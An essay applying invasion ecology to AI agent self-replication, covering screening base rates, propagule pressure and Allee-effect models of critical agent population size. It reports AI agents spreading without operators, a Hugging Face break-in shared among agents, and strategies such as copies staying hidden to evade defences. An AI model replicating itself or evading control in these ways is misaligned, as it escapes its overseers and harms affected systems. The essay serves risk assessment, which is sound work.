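The test on plants of known behaviour would not reveal this. If half of the plants in a test are weeds, about 86% of the plants the screen flags will be weeds. That share is higher than at the border because weeds make up more of the test plants, even though the screen is no more accurate.

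The table shows the same calculation with the 6% that Jeschke and Pyšek found for introduced plants and the 16% they found for introduced species in general.

| Base rate | Harmful species per 1,000 | Caught | Harmless species wrongly flagged | Flagged species that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| 6% | 60 | 54 | 141 | 28% |
| 16% | 160 | 144 | 126 | 53% |

The argument about the tens rule affects how often a border screen is wrong when it rejects a plant. If the higher rates are right, about half or somewhat more of its rejections are mistakes, which many people would accept. If those rates are too high because failed introductions went unrecorded, most of its rejections are mistakes.

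The screen is still useful when only 2% of imported species are harmful. A flagged species is more than five times as likely to be harmful as a random import, and only 2 of the 835 that pass are harmful. But officials who reject all flagged plants turn away about eight harmless ones for every harmful one, so rejecting them is worthwhile only if a harmful plant costs more than about eight times what a harmless one is worth. Smith and colleagues arrived at much the same ratio.

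For garden plants, that condition seems easy to meet. A nursery barred from importing one shrub can usually sell another, whereas a weed may cost farmers money every year from then on. In 2007 the ecologists Reuben Keller and David Lodge and the economist David Finnoff analyzed Australian ornamental plants and concluded that screening pays for itself. The objection is stronger for a new crop or a promising insect for pest control, where wrongly rejecting a species means losing something valuable.

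Screening also requires deciding which species count as harmful. Haubrock and colleagues describe the black locust, a tree that holds soil in place and provides nectar for bees but reduces native biodiversity. An official has to accept or reject it, and a forester and a conservationist would probably disagree about which to do.

### How often does software spread?

To use the same arithmetic for AI agents, we would need a base rate. Computer viruses have a rough one. In the early 1990s the IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White tracked virus incidents in a large, stable group of PCs. They reported in 1993 that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents. This was partly because many viruses spread too slowly to survive. A virus dies out if each infected machine passes it to fewer than one other machine, on average, before users clean it. Crawley and Tanaka's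 growth condition for independent AI agents has the same form.

For computer viruses, the records distorted the fraction in the opposite direction. Antivirus companies collected thousands of viruses that had never infected a member of the public, often because the author had posted them to a bulletin board or sent them straight to the company. Researchers called these "zoo" viruses, as opposed to those "in the wild". They are comparable to animals that never escaped captivity, so counting them as failed invasions makes viruses look worse at spreading than they were.

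Computer viruses copy themselves, so they have the right mechanism for this comparison, but the figures on them are still weak evidence about AI agents. Viruses in 1993 spread mostly on floppy disks and, like WannaCry, could not work out new attacks. A larger share of AI worms than of those viruses can probably spread, but there are too few cases to check.

Open-weight models offer a much larger count. In 2024 Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk analysed 348,181 models on the Hugging Face platform. Over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. Even the tens rule predicts more success for newcomers than this. But many of the uploads are experiments or small variations on someone else's model, and it is unclear whether variants of one model should count as separate species. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same file also inflate the download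 totals.

The larger problem is that downloads count introductions, so they cannot serve as a rate of invasion. A download is like a sale at a garden centre, which puts a plant in one more garden whether or not it could survive without a gardener. A model with ten million downloads may be unable to keep itself running, and a model with only ten may be dangerous if one of the people who downloaded it wants to build a worm. Download figures can still help a safety institute choose which models to test first, since a few thousand account for nearly all the copies in use.

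No AI agent has yet spread without an operator's support. When something has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians take 3/n as a rough upper limit on its probability. If developers had released 300 capable models and none had spread by itself, the limit would be about 1%. But the calculation assumes that the next model resembles the previous 300, and models have been improving at the skills needed to spread.

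### Testing a model before release

A developer testing a model before release is in much the same position as the quarantine officer, and most of the available tests resemble the questions about traits. RepliBench, for example, measures abilities such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on a new machine. These abilities bear more directly on spread than leaf size does. Still, they do not determine whether an agent will try to spread, how many copies people will run or what defences it will meet, just as a plant's traits do not determine how many gardeners will buy it.

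Climate matching carries over well to AI agents. An agent that copies its model can spread only to machines able to run that model, and a tester can identify those machines before release. Zhou and Freeman did this for a small model on nine types of hardware. As with the pines, a match makes spread possible but doesn't make it likely.

"Invasive elsewhere" is much harder to apply to AI models, because a new model has little or no record anywhere else. A plant may have a fifty-year record in Florida before anyone takes it to Queensland, but a company can offer a new model to most of the world on the same day, and anyone can download the model once the company publishes its weights. The closest substitute is a record of how the model behaved on the developer's own computers or in a trial with a small group of customers. OpenAI had such a record in the message board that its agents used in May,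 two months before the Hugging Face attack.

A model's predecessors are another possible source of evidence. The Australian questionnaire gives points for weedy relatives, which are a reasonable guide when species change slowly. But Claude Opus 4.6 came less than a year after Opus 4 and did far better in Palisade's tests of breaking in and installing a model, so anyone relying on the older model's record would have badly underestimated the newer one. A predecessor's clean record is therefore little reassurance, though a bad one is a good reason to examine the new model more closely.

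The base-rate formula applies to tests of AI models as it does to plants, but for models all three inputs are guesses. Botanists can measure how many weeds their questionnaire catches because they have hundreds of known weeds to try it on. AI researchers have no models known to have spread by themselves. They can train a model to misbehave and see whether a test catches it, though a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Unlike plants, some models also notice that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

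AI models are much quicker to retest than plants. Growing a suspect shrub in an isolated plot takes years, while a tester can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon. If the screen in the example above flags a model, the chance that the model is harmful is 11%. If a second test with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to about 42%, and after a third it is about 81%. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. Running the same test three times would mostly repeat the same errors, so the tests need to differ in their tasks, their surroundings and preferably the people who wrote them.

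The comparison with species is weaker still once a model is in use. When an agent fails, its developer finds out why, changes it and releases it again, sometimes within weeks, whereas nobody redesigned the starling after the failure in Portland. A series of versions can therefore have a high chance of success even if each one is unlikely to succeed. If every version had an independent 10% chance, ten versions would have a 65% chance of at least one success, and versions that improve would do better. Developers aim for agents that do useful work and follow instructions, and they do not reward agents for running away. But many of the skills that make an agent useful, such as finding its way around an unfamiliar computer and recovering from errors, are ones it would also need to survive without an operator.

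Populations of the same species can have different prospects. Vercken and colleagues found that three strains of one tiny wasp, which look the same, differed consistently in their risk of extinction. An agent's name can also cover different systems, because the agent can change after it has passed its tests. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can connect its files to a stronger model and leave everything else the same, including its name, memory and accounts, but the old test results no longer describe it. Crawley and Tanaka recommend estimating the danger again for each new generation of models, and they warn that testing a few agents does not show that a large group is safe. A test result is therefore valid only for the model, tools and number of agents tested, and a change in any of them is a reason to test again.

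## How much does the number of arrivals matter?

Most ecologists regard the number of arrivals as the most consistent predictor of whether a species will establish. Some call it the field's null model, the explanation to rule out before considering others, while a few think this badly overstates its importance. A border agency can limit how many specimens of a plant are imported, but it can't change how often the plant has invaded other countries.

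Propagule pressure combines propagule size, the number of individuals in one release, with propagule number, the number of separate releases. (A propagule is anything that can start a new population, such as a seed, a piece of root or a pair of birds.) Releasing 100 sparrows in one afternoon introduces as many birds as releasing 10 each spring for ten years. Whether the two are equally likely to establish a population depends on why small groups die out.

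### The simplest model

Suppose every founder can reproduce without a mate, as a bacterium does. Each member gives birth at rate b and dies at a lower rate d, so the population grows on average. A population of one can still die out, because the founder may die before it reproduces.

Let q be the probability that one founder's line, meaning the founder and all its descendants, eventually dies out. The first event in the founder's life is a death with probability d/(b + d), which ends the line, or a birth with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two members, each in the position that the founder was in, and both of their lines have to die out. So

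q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and d/b is the right one when births outpace deaths. If n founders arrive and their fates are independent, all their lines die out with probability (d/b)^n. The chance of establishment is therefore

P = 1 − (d/b)^n

If deaths match or outpace births, every line dies out sooner or later, however many founders there are.

If there are 98 deaths for every 100 births (d/b = 0.98), one founder has a 2% chance of establishing a population, 10 founders have about 18%, and 100 have about 87%. Xue and Leibler (2017), in *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations*, derive the same result for a habitat whose carrying capacity is limited but much larger than the founding group. Most extinctions happen early. With one birth and 0.98 deaths per member per year, about half of the populations started by a single founder die out within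 a year, and about 90% within ten years.

The chance of establishment depends on the ratio of the death rate d to the birth rate b, but the growth rate depends on the difference between them, so a line started by a faster-growing type can be more likely to die out. Xue and Leibler compare a type with b = 2 and d = 1 to a type with b = 0.5 and d = 0.1. The first type grows at a rate of 1 and the second at 0.4, but a single founder's line dies out 50% of the time in the first type and 20% in the second. Fast growth is the better strategy when individuals move to new places constantly, and survival is better when they rarely move. At intermediate rates of movement, a species can do best by producing some of each type, which biologists call bet-hedging.

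### Large releases or many releases?

Chance deaths alone give no reason to prefer either. Ten releases of 10 fail with probability (d/b)^100, the same as one release of 100.

Bad years do give a reason. A drought or a hard winter can kill a whole release at once, so the founders' fates are no longer independent. Duncan, Cassey and colleagues (2019), in *A general model for alien species richness*, handle this by giving each release its own value of p, the chance that one founder leaves a surviving line (1 − d/b in the simple model):

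P = 1 − (1 − p₁)^N₁ × (1 − p₂)^N₂ × …

Here N₁ is the number of founders in the first release, N₂ the number in the second, and so on. If p never changes, only the total number of founders matters. If p varies from one release to the next, many small releases are more likely to succeed than one large release with the same total. Suppose that half of all years are so dry that every newcomer dies, and that d/b is 0.98 in the others. One release of 100 then has a 43% chance of establishing, while ten releases of 10 in different years have a 62% chance.

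Larger groups of founders also have a genetic advantage. The descendants of a few founders soon have to mate with relatives, which brings out harmful genes, and a small group carries only a sample of its species' genetic variety. *Biological invasions, climate change and genomics* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Forsman, which controlled for group size and found that more varied groups of founders were more likely to establish. Small groups also lose some of the variety they start with. *Climate‐Associated Genetic Variation in Native and Introduced Populations of Eustenopus villosus*, a study of a weevil that attacks the weed yellow starthistle, describes this loss as a danger for groups of fewer than about 100 individuals. The weevil may have kept its variety in the western United States because the programme that introduced it released 1,445 individuals.

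Genetic variety helps an introduced species but isn't always necessary. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions*, varied populations are more likely than clones to survive pests and diseases, but single clones have caused many plant invasions. If a species does need variety, several releases from different regions provide more of it than one large release from a single stock.

The main reason to expect large releases to do better is that some animals need others of their species to breed or survive. If five birds are released, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them are the same sex. In some species, individuals also find mates or defend themselves better in larger groups, which is called an Allee effect. In such species, ten separate groups of 10 may all fail in a place where one group of 100 would succeed.

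Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, used red flour beetles to test whether one large release or several smaller ones works better. They put 20 beetles into each new habitat, either all at once or as 10 in each of two generations, 5 in each of four, or 4 in each of five. Over seven generations, the beetles were generally more likely to establish when released in more, smaller groups. This held in stable habitats as well as fluctuating ones, so bad years cannot be the whole explanation. The beetles also established more often than those in a simulation without genetics, and Koontz and colleagues suspect that genes account for the difference. In an earlier experiment that also held the total constant, one large release worked best for a small shrimp-like animal, so neither rule seems to hold for all species.

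### What the data show

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, searched about 3,000 papers and found 56 studies that measured the link between the number of founders and establishment. The average correlation was about 0.44 (0.47 on the transformed scale they used, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.59). The effect was no weaker in worldwide surveys than in small field plots. It was weaker in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner.

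In the eleven studies that were experiments with usable raw data, a tenfold rise in founders multiplied the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11. For example, if 10 founders have a 20% chance, 100 would have about 74%. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 founders, with success unlikely at 10 and highly likely at 100. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep releases of unwanted species in single figures, ideally at zero.

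The experiments avoid an old worry about historical records, that people may have released more of the birds that were already doing well. Moulton and Cropper, who press this worry hardest, reanalyzed a published database of 832 bird releases. Their paper, *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (2019), reports that 28% of releases of 2 to 10 birds succeeded, against 34% of releases of 11 to 100, which was not a significant difference. They then sorted all 832 releases into 38 classes by number of birds released and again found no significant trend.

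An ordinary analysis of the individual releases did show a positive effect, but Moulton and Cropper distrust it because the database treats the whole United States as one location and adds up birds released over many years. Its total for the common pheasant is 4,114,235, and managers often released more game birds for hunters after a species had established. Large releases could also fail. Minnesota released 85,000 chukar partridges, but the species never established in any eastern state. Moulton and Cropper argue that successful introductions are all alike while each failure can have its own cause, an idea they adapt from the opening of *Anna Karenina*.

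Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed the same 832 releases. They argue that 2 to 10 birds is too narrow a range to show anything, since groups that small usually fail. The 38 classes held from 4 to 227 releases each, and a clear trend appeared once the researchers weighted each class by its number of releases. When they analysed the releases individually and allowed for the type of bird and the location, a tenfold rise in founders multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6. Earlier work had also found the effect among birds released only once, where topping up cannot explain it.

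The reply has the stronger statistical argument, but Moulton and Cropper have a point that other factors also affect whether an introduction succeeds. In the reply's own model, the number of founders explains about 12% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the type of bird and the location brings the total to 48%. Blackburn and colleagues accept that even a very large release cannot make up for an unsuitable place.

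The records may also overstate how often small releases succeed. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, checked the original sources for 23 supposed cases of birds establishing from fewer than 30 founders and could confirm only two. In many of the others, nobody had recorded how many birds there were, or more had arrived from other releases. If such errors are common in the database, the true success rate for 2 to 10 birds is below 28%, and the number of arrivals matters more than either side's analysis suggests.

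Some ecologists had also suspected that New Zealand, which has unusually good records of the birds that settlers introduced, was producing the whole pattern. Cassey and colleagues tested this "Kiwi" effect, grouping the eight studies that used those records so that the same birds would not count eight times. The New Zealand effect was strong (0.74), but its interval (0.48 to 0.99) overlapped the interval for the average of all studies. So New Zealand may raise the average a little, but it does not create the pattern.

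The gap between 11 and 2.6 shows a limit of the simple formula. With a fixed d/b, a tenfold rise in founders always multiplies the odds of establishment by at least ten, and a rise from 10 to 100 founders multiplies them by 29 when d/b = 0.98. Chance deaths alone therefore cannot explain the bird records. *Quantifying invasion risk* (Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues, 2014) shows that differences between places can. When some places are better than others, the chance of establishment falls most for large groups, because extra founders make no difference where none of them can survive.

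The clearest case is the dung beetles that Australia's national science agency released across the continent between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung. Duncan (2016) analysed two of the species in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*. Releases of *Onthophagus gazella* ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, and small releases succeeded almost as often as large ones. The outcome depended instead on temperature. All 37 releases at sites where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15°C failed, and all 172 at sites where it averaged above 25°C succeeded.

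For the other species, *Onitis alexis*, the number of beetles did matter. Most sites were about equally poor, and Duncan estimates that a single beetle had about a 0.2% chance of leaving a surviving line. That gives 60 beetles roughly an 11% chance of establishing and 2,000 beetles about a 98% chance. But the fitted curve did not separate the actual successes from the failures well, so these percentages are rough.

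### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand trials

AI agents arrive in larger numbers than most introduced animals. A company can start ten thousand at once, and do it again when the next model comes out. If only the number of independent founders mattered, AI agents would be far above the range from 10 to 100.

Most of these agents depend on an operator, so they don't count as founders. For them n is zero, however many the company runs.

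The formula fits agents that could carry on without an operator better than it fits birds, because an agent needs no mate. In the notation of Crawley and Tanaka, d/b is μ/(κq) when each success adds one unit. In Palisade's strictest test, about 6% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, if 5% of copies dropped out per attempt, d/b would be 0.83, and ten founders would have an 84% chance of establishing. If 7% dropped out, the chance would be zero for any number of founders. The calculation shows how sharply the chance of establishing depends on the two rates, but it isn't a forecast, because the 6% comes from a laboratory test.

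It also assumes that the agents' fates are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Copies have the same knowledge and the same blind spots, and a defence that stops one will often stop the rest. Suppose that the agents can spread only through one flaw in a common server program, and that there is a 5% chance that the flaw is still open when they get out. If it is open, d/b is 0.98. The chance of establishment is then

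P = 0.05 × (1 − 0.98^n)

which never exceeds 5%, even with a million agents. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, every agent depends on a separate flaw with its own 5% chance of being open. In the other, the agents get out in ten equal batches at different times, and each batch depends on a new flaw.

| Agents in total | A separate flaw for each agent | One flaw for all | Ten batches, a new flaw for each |
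|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0% | 36% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0% | 40% |

When all the agents depend on one flaw, a hundred are nearly as likely to succeed as ten thousand. Ten batches raise the maximum chance of success to 40%, because each batch is a separate chance for the shared condition to be met. A safety team estimating its exposure should therefore count model versions, configurations and occasions, and give less weight to the total number of agents running.

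Real copies fall somewhere between the separate-flaw and shared-flaw columns. A model picks its words partly at random, so identical copies can act differently. For example, the same model refused Palisade's task in some runs and attempted it in others.

Evidence on large groups of agents suggests that the overlap is considerable. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study of software tasks in which the pass rate rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. On such a curve, going from 512 agents to 1,024 raises the pass rate only as much as going from one to two. If 16 agents have a 10% chance of success between them, 463 would have about a 95% chance if their attempts were independent, but only 20% on the curve that Crawley and Tanaka use as an illustration. A likely reason is that some tasks are beyond the model, so every copy fails them. But the tasks in the study did not involve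 spreading to new machines, and OpenAI's published results for multiple agents on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

Agents can also share what they find, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Sharing speeds up a group that has found an opening, but it doesn't raise the 5% ceiling, because agents have nothing to share when the flaw is closed.

### Which reasons survive copying

A small group of founders risks inbreeding, or being all one sex. Neither risk applies to AI agents, because they do not mate and a copied file is no worse for having few ancestors.

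Agents can still be lost by chance, for example when a budget runs out or a permission is revoked. Where these losses strike one agent at a time, more arrivals help, as they do for beetles. But agents that share an account can all lose it at once, which is more like a hard winter than the chance death of one animal. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the share of agents lost does not depend on how many there are, but they suggest relaxing this assumption because a larger population may be easier to detect. If it is, extra arrivals could lower the chances of survival for agents already there.

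Exact copies of an agent still face varied environments, because defences differ between networks and a network that is secure this month may be vulnerable next month. So the argument for many small releases also applies to them, as long as they are released in different places or at different times.

Copies of an AI agent lack the variety that helps mixed groups of founders survive pests. Different prompts restore some variety by leading agents to search different places and try different methods, though the model's knowledge and most of its habits stay the same. Different tools change which systems an agent can reach. Using different models probably adds the most variety, since one model may not share another's weaknesses. If each of five models depended on a separate condition with an independent 5% chance of being met, the ceiling on the chance that at least one becomes established would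 rise from 5% to about 23%. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some weaknesses, so the real gain would be smaller.

Bet-hedging in Xue and Leibler's sense could occur even among copies of a single model. One copy could be prompted to replicate as fast as possible, and another to stay hidden and replicate rarely. Their files would be identical, but a defence that caught the fast ones might miss the hidden ones.

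## Is there a population size below which newcomers die out?

In the simplest model of establishment, each extra founder slightly raises the chance of success, and there is no threshold population size. Some species do have a threshold, because their members fare worse in small groups than in large ones. This pattern is called the Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and E. S. Bowen put goldfish in water containing colloidal silver, which is poisonous to them, and found that fish in groups lived longer than fish on their own. Crawley and Tanaka cite this experiment in arguing that AI agents could also have a critical population size.

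### Weak and strong Allee effects

An Allee effect is weak if a small population grows more slowly per member than a somewhat larger one but still grows. It is strong if the population shrinks whenever it is below some critical size. To describe the strong form, ecologists add a bracket to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

A is the critical population size and K is the carrying capacity, as before. The first bracket is negative when N is below A and positive when N is above it. With r = 0.5 a year, A = 200 and K = 1,000, a population of 100 loses about 22 members a year, one of 200 stays the same size, and one of 300 gains about 52. The symbol r now stands for the rate per member at which a tiny population shrinks.

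A population of exactly 200 won't stay there for long, because a few extra deaths send it towards zero and a few extra births send it towards 1,000.

In the weak form, even very small populations grow. The first bracket becomes (N − A)/K, with A between −K and 0. If A is −200, growth per member starts at about 10% a year, rises to 18% when the population reaches 400, and falls to zero at 1,000.

The causes include trouble finding mates and weaker defence in small groups. A bird can eat only so many cicadas in a day, so each cicada is safer among thousands. Animals that hunt together may get less food in a small group. African wild dogs leave an adult behind to guard the pups, which can leave a small pack short of hunters.

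These effects are hard to demonstrate in nature because animals in sparse populations are hard to find. Laboratory experiments can miss them because the animals are kept close together. When Vercken and colleagues started 108 populations of tiny wasps with 1 to 20 females each, growth per member simply fell as numbers rose, but the females had already mated and lived in tubes 10 centimetres long. Small founding groups in small habitats were nevertheless more likely to die out, though only from the third generation on, possibly as a delayed effect of losing genetic variety.

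### The spongy moth

The spongy moth, a European insect formerly called the gypsy moth, is one of the best-documented cases in the wild. It was introduced near Boston in 1869, and its caterpillars eat the leaves of more than 300 kinds of tree. According to *Spongy moths from Europe and Asia*, it has reached 20 American states and 5 Canadian provinces, and managing it costs an estimated $3.2 billion a year.

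Females of the European strain cannot fly. They release a scent, and males have a few days to find them. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* assumes that males search for females independently. If each male has a chance λ of finding a given female, and n males are around, she stays unmated with probability e^(−λn).

This implies a critical population size. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that a mated female leaves, on average, three daughters that survive and stay in the area. The population holds steady if a third of the females mate, which takes about four males within range. With two males, only 18% of females mate, so the next generation is smaller even though each mated female still leaves three such daughters on average.

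Moths also wander off, so a colony needs enough area as well as enough moths. Mates are plentiful in the middle of a patch, but moths at the edge drift out to places where they will probably find none. A round patch with a radius of 1 kilometre has five times as much edge per unit of area as one with a radius of 5 kilometres. Theory therefore predicts a critical area, below which losses at the edge exceed growth in the middle.

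Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, tested this with 1996 to 2008 records from scented traps along the moth's advancing front. They mapped isolated patches where every trap had caught a male, and checked whether any trap in the patch caught one the next year. In all 12 pairs of years, larger patches were more likely to persist. In 10 of the 12, patches that were dense for their size were also more likely to persist. The critical area, at which half of the patches vanished within a year, was between 1 and 100 square kilometres in most places where traps caught moths.

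The evidence is observational, and some patches may have persisted because moths kept arriving from the main population. Vercken and colleagues controlled for location in their statistics, which removes part of this problem. Their model of moth mating and dispersal, which used published figures on the insect's biology, also produced a strong Allee effect, so the pattern has a known mechanism.

The traps belong to Slow the Spread, an American programme that monitors a band about 170 kilometres wide from Wisconsin to North Carolina. It sets more than 100,000 traps a year to find small colonies ahead of the main population. During the study, it treated less than 2% of the band each year. One common treatment is to scatter flakes of synthetic scent, which mislead males searching for females. In the example above, if the flakes cut λ from 0.1 to 0.01, the colony needs about 40 males within range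 rather than four. A colony of 20 would then shrink instead of growing, even though the flakes kill no moths.

The programme has not stopped the moth, and *Spongy moths from Europe and Asia* describes its spread as unchecked. New colonies keep appearing because people carry moths up to hundreds of kilometres. Many of these colonies fail because of an Allee effect, as *The spread of non‐native species* explains, and the programme causes more of them to fail.

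### Crawley and Tanaka's model

AI agents do not mate, so any critical population size they have must come from something more like the wild dogs' shared hunting. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, it comes from agents working together to get the resources for more agents.

Agents that act alone have no critical size, because twice as many units make twice as many additions and suffer twice as many losses.

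In the collaborative version of the model, all N units work on one shared attempt at a time. The chance that it succeeds, p(N), depends on how many units take part, and a success lets each member add κ units on average. With τ as the time per attempt and μ as the share of units lost in that time, the equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If a success adds half a unit per member (κ = 0.50) and 10% of units drop out per attempt (μ = 0.10), p_crit is 0.20. If κ is no larger than μ, even certain success cannot make the population grow. The equation has the same form as the one for lone agents, but p changes with N, so a group can be too small to break even while a larger group of the same agents grows.

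The model then needs a rule for how p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of choices, such as which machine to try and which weakness to use. Three assumptions give the rule:

- If each choice has B options on average, searching one step deeper takes B times as much work.
- Each extra step of depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that have so far ended in failure. The size of this fraction depends on a number ρ.
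- Useful work is proportional to the number of agents.

Together they give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, and p_ref is the success rate of that group. β, the collaboration gain, sets how fast failures become rarer as the group grows. A β of 0.035 could arise, for example, if each choice had ten options and one more step of depth resolved about 8% of the remaining failures. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

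N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

The numerator is the failure rate of the tested group, and the denominator is the highest failure rate at which a population can hold steady.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that 10% of their attempts succeed, when they need 20% to break even. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4% of the failures, so 32 agents succeed about 12% of the time. The critical size is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The test would correctly show that 16 agents die out, but 500 of the same agents would multiply.

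### How far the threshold moves

The exponent 1/β is about 29 in this example, so a small change in any input changes the answer a lot.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Break-even success rate | β | Critical population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.035 | about 463 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | about 86 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | about 5,800 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.035 | about 2,900 |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.035 | about 244 |

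Sampling error alone makes the critical size hard to estimate. If the laboratory ran 100 attempts and 10 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Even if the laboratory knew β and the break-even rate exactly, the critical size could then be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900.

Luck also matters, because the equation describes the average over many imagined populations. If all the units share one attempt, then with the figures above the whole population grows by 40% after a success and shrinks by 10% after a failure. At the break-even success rate of 0.20, one success and four failures leave it at 92% of its starting size. A few lucky populations keep the average from falling while the typical one declines. The typical population needs a success rate of about 0.238 to hold steady, which takes about 1,900 agents rather than 463. The difference shrinks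 if successes and losses come in smaller steps.

Many introduced animals die out because too few arrive at a time to pass the threshold set by a strong Allee effect. A threshold of 463 or 5,800 would not protect against AI agents, because a company can start 10,000 at once.

### What the model takes for granted

Crawley and Tanaka state their assumptions openly and suggest how to relax several of them.

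κ stays constant only while resources are plentiful. If scarcity halved it, the break-even rate would double to 0.40 and the critical size would rise to about 1.7 million. Agents that need machines with large GPUs could run short well before they reached a size at which the model has them multiplying.

The critical size depends as much on the assumption that each success adds units in proportion to the population as it does on collaboration. This assumption is reasonable if every member can use one agent's discovery, as when hundreds of agents used the way into Hugging Face that one agent had found. It is less reasonable if a success yields a single server. Suppose that each success added 50 units regardless of group size. A group of 16 would then gain 5 units per attempt on average and lose fewer than 2, while a group of 463 would gain 10 and lose 46. Small populations would grow and large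 ones would shrink until both settled at about 73 units.

The model also holds the loss rate μ constant, though larger populations may be easier to detect. In the example, doubling the population raises additions by only about one unit per hundred members per attempt. If each doubling also raised the loss rate by one percentage point, say from 10% to 11%, additions would never catch up with losses and there would be no critical size. The loss rate could instead fall as the population grows, since members of a large group could replace one another's lost accounts.

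Useful work may also grow more slowly than the number of agents, because agents duplicate work and spend time on messages. If it grows as N^0.72, the critical size in the example rises from 463 to 1,714. If it levels off because everything passes through one channel or evaluator, a critical size exists only when β is large enough, and otherwise every population dies out. If crowding eventually reduces useful work, populations can be too large to grow as well as too small. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, while smaller and larger ones decline. They add that this happens only if crowding is unavoidable, since agents that can stand idle or split into separate groups can avoid it.

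Splitting up hurts the agents, though, because N counts only units that work together, and agents that cannot reach one another are like moths too far apart to mate. In the example, a thousand agents in isolated groups of 16 would decline just as a single group of 16 would.

The last assumption is that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Crawley and Tanaka take this from other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found this trend in the number of steps that models completed in simulated cyberattacks, and OpenAI found it in mathematics problems, but neither measured whether agents can add more agents. The formula also implies that a large enough group will succeed almost every time. But if its targets are secure, no number of agents will get in, and the success rate will level off below 1 and perhaps below the break-even rate.

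### What larger groups of agents can do

Several experiments in 2026 measured how results change as the number of agents grows. The largest, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), gave agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, with no internet access and no leader to assign the work. On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed was 19.3% with 1 agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of those tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with 1 agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

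These results correspond to a β of about 0.026 for the five tasks and 0.056 for pandoc in Crawley and Tanaka's formula. Those values are close to their illustrative 0.035, but β rose from about 0.008 between 1 and 8 agents to 0.055 between 8 and 32. From the results for up to 8 agents alone, we would conclude that extra agents hardly help and put the critical size in the example at tens of millions. The measure is also lenient, because a program can pass some of its tests, whereas a partly installed copy of an agent doesn't run.

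The closest public data on cybersecurity come from OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents writing working exploits for known flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β separately for five reasoning-length settings and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, that range puts the critical size between about 88 and about 1,800. For difficult web searches, β was between 0.11 and 0.33, which would put the critical size below 50. Each fit uses three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the results only as a check that the data don't contradict the model.

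In other experiments, large groups stopped improving or got worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up GPU code to attacking a browser. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

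*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off in physics research. On one problem, the best result was 7.1 with 5 agents, 10.6 with 18 and 10.8 with 48. On another, 5 agents did as well as 48. In *s³* (2026), agents trained in groups of four kept their advantage at pooling information when they worked in groups of up to twelve, but every method struggled with groups of sixteen.

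Part of the reason is that agents spend time coordinating with one another. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run small organisations in which a lead agent hires up to eight specialists. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The amount of code written grew as N^0.41 overall, where N is the number of specialists, with exponents of 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. N excludes the lead agent, which Zarov and colleagues warn may make growth look slower than it is. On a set of long research and engineering problems, organisations with two or four specialists did slightly better than a single agent, and those with eight did slightly worse.

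These results do not rule out a critical size, but they suggest that the size of the most effective team may matter more than the total population. If teams larger than about ten do no better, and each team keeps what it wins, a population of a thousand is effectively a hundred separate teams. Growth then depends on whether one such team breaks even, regardless of how many teams there are. Population size would matter again if the teams shared what they found, since one team's discovery could then help all the others.

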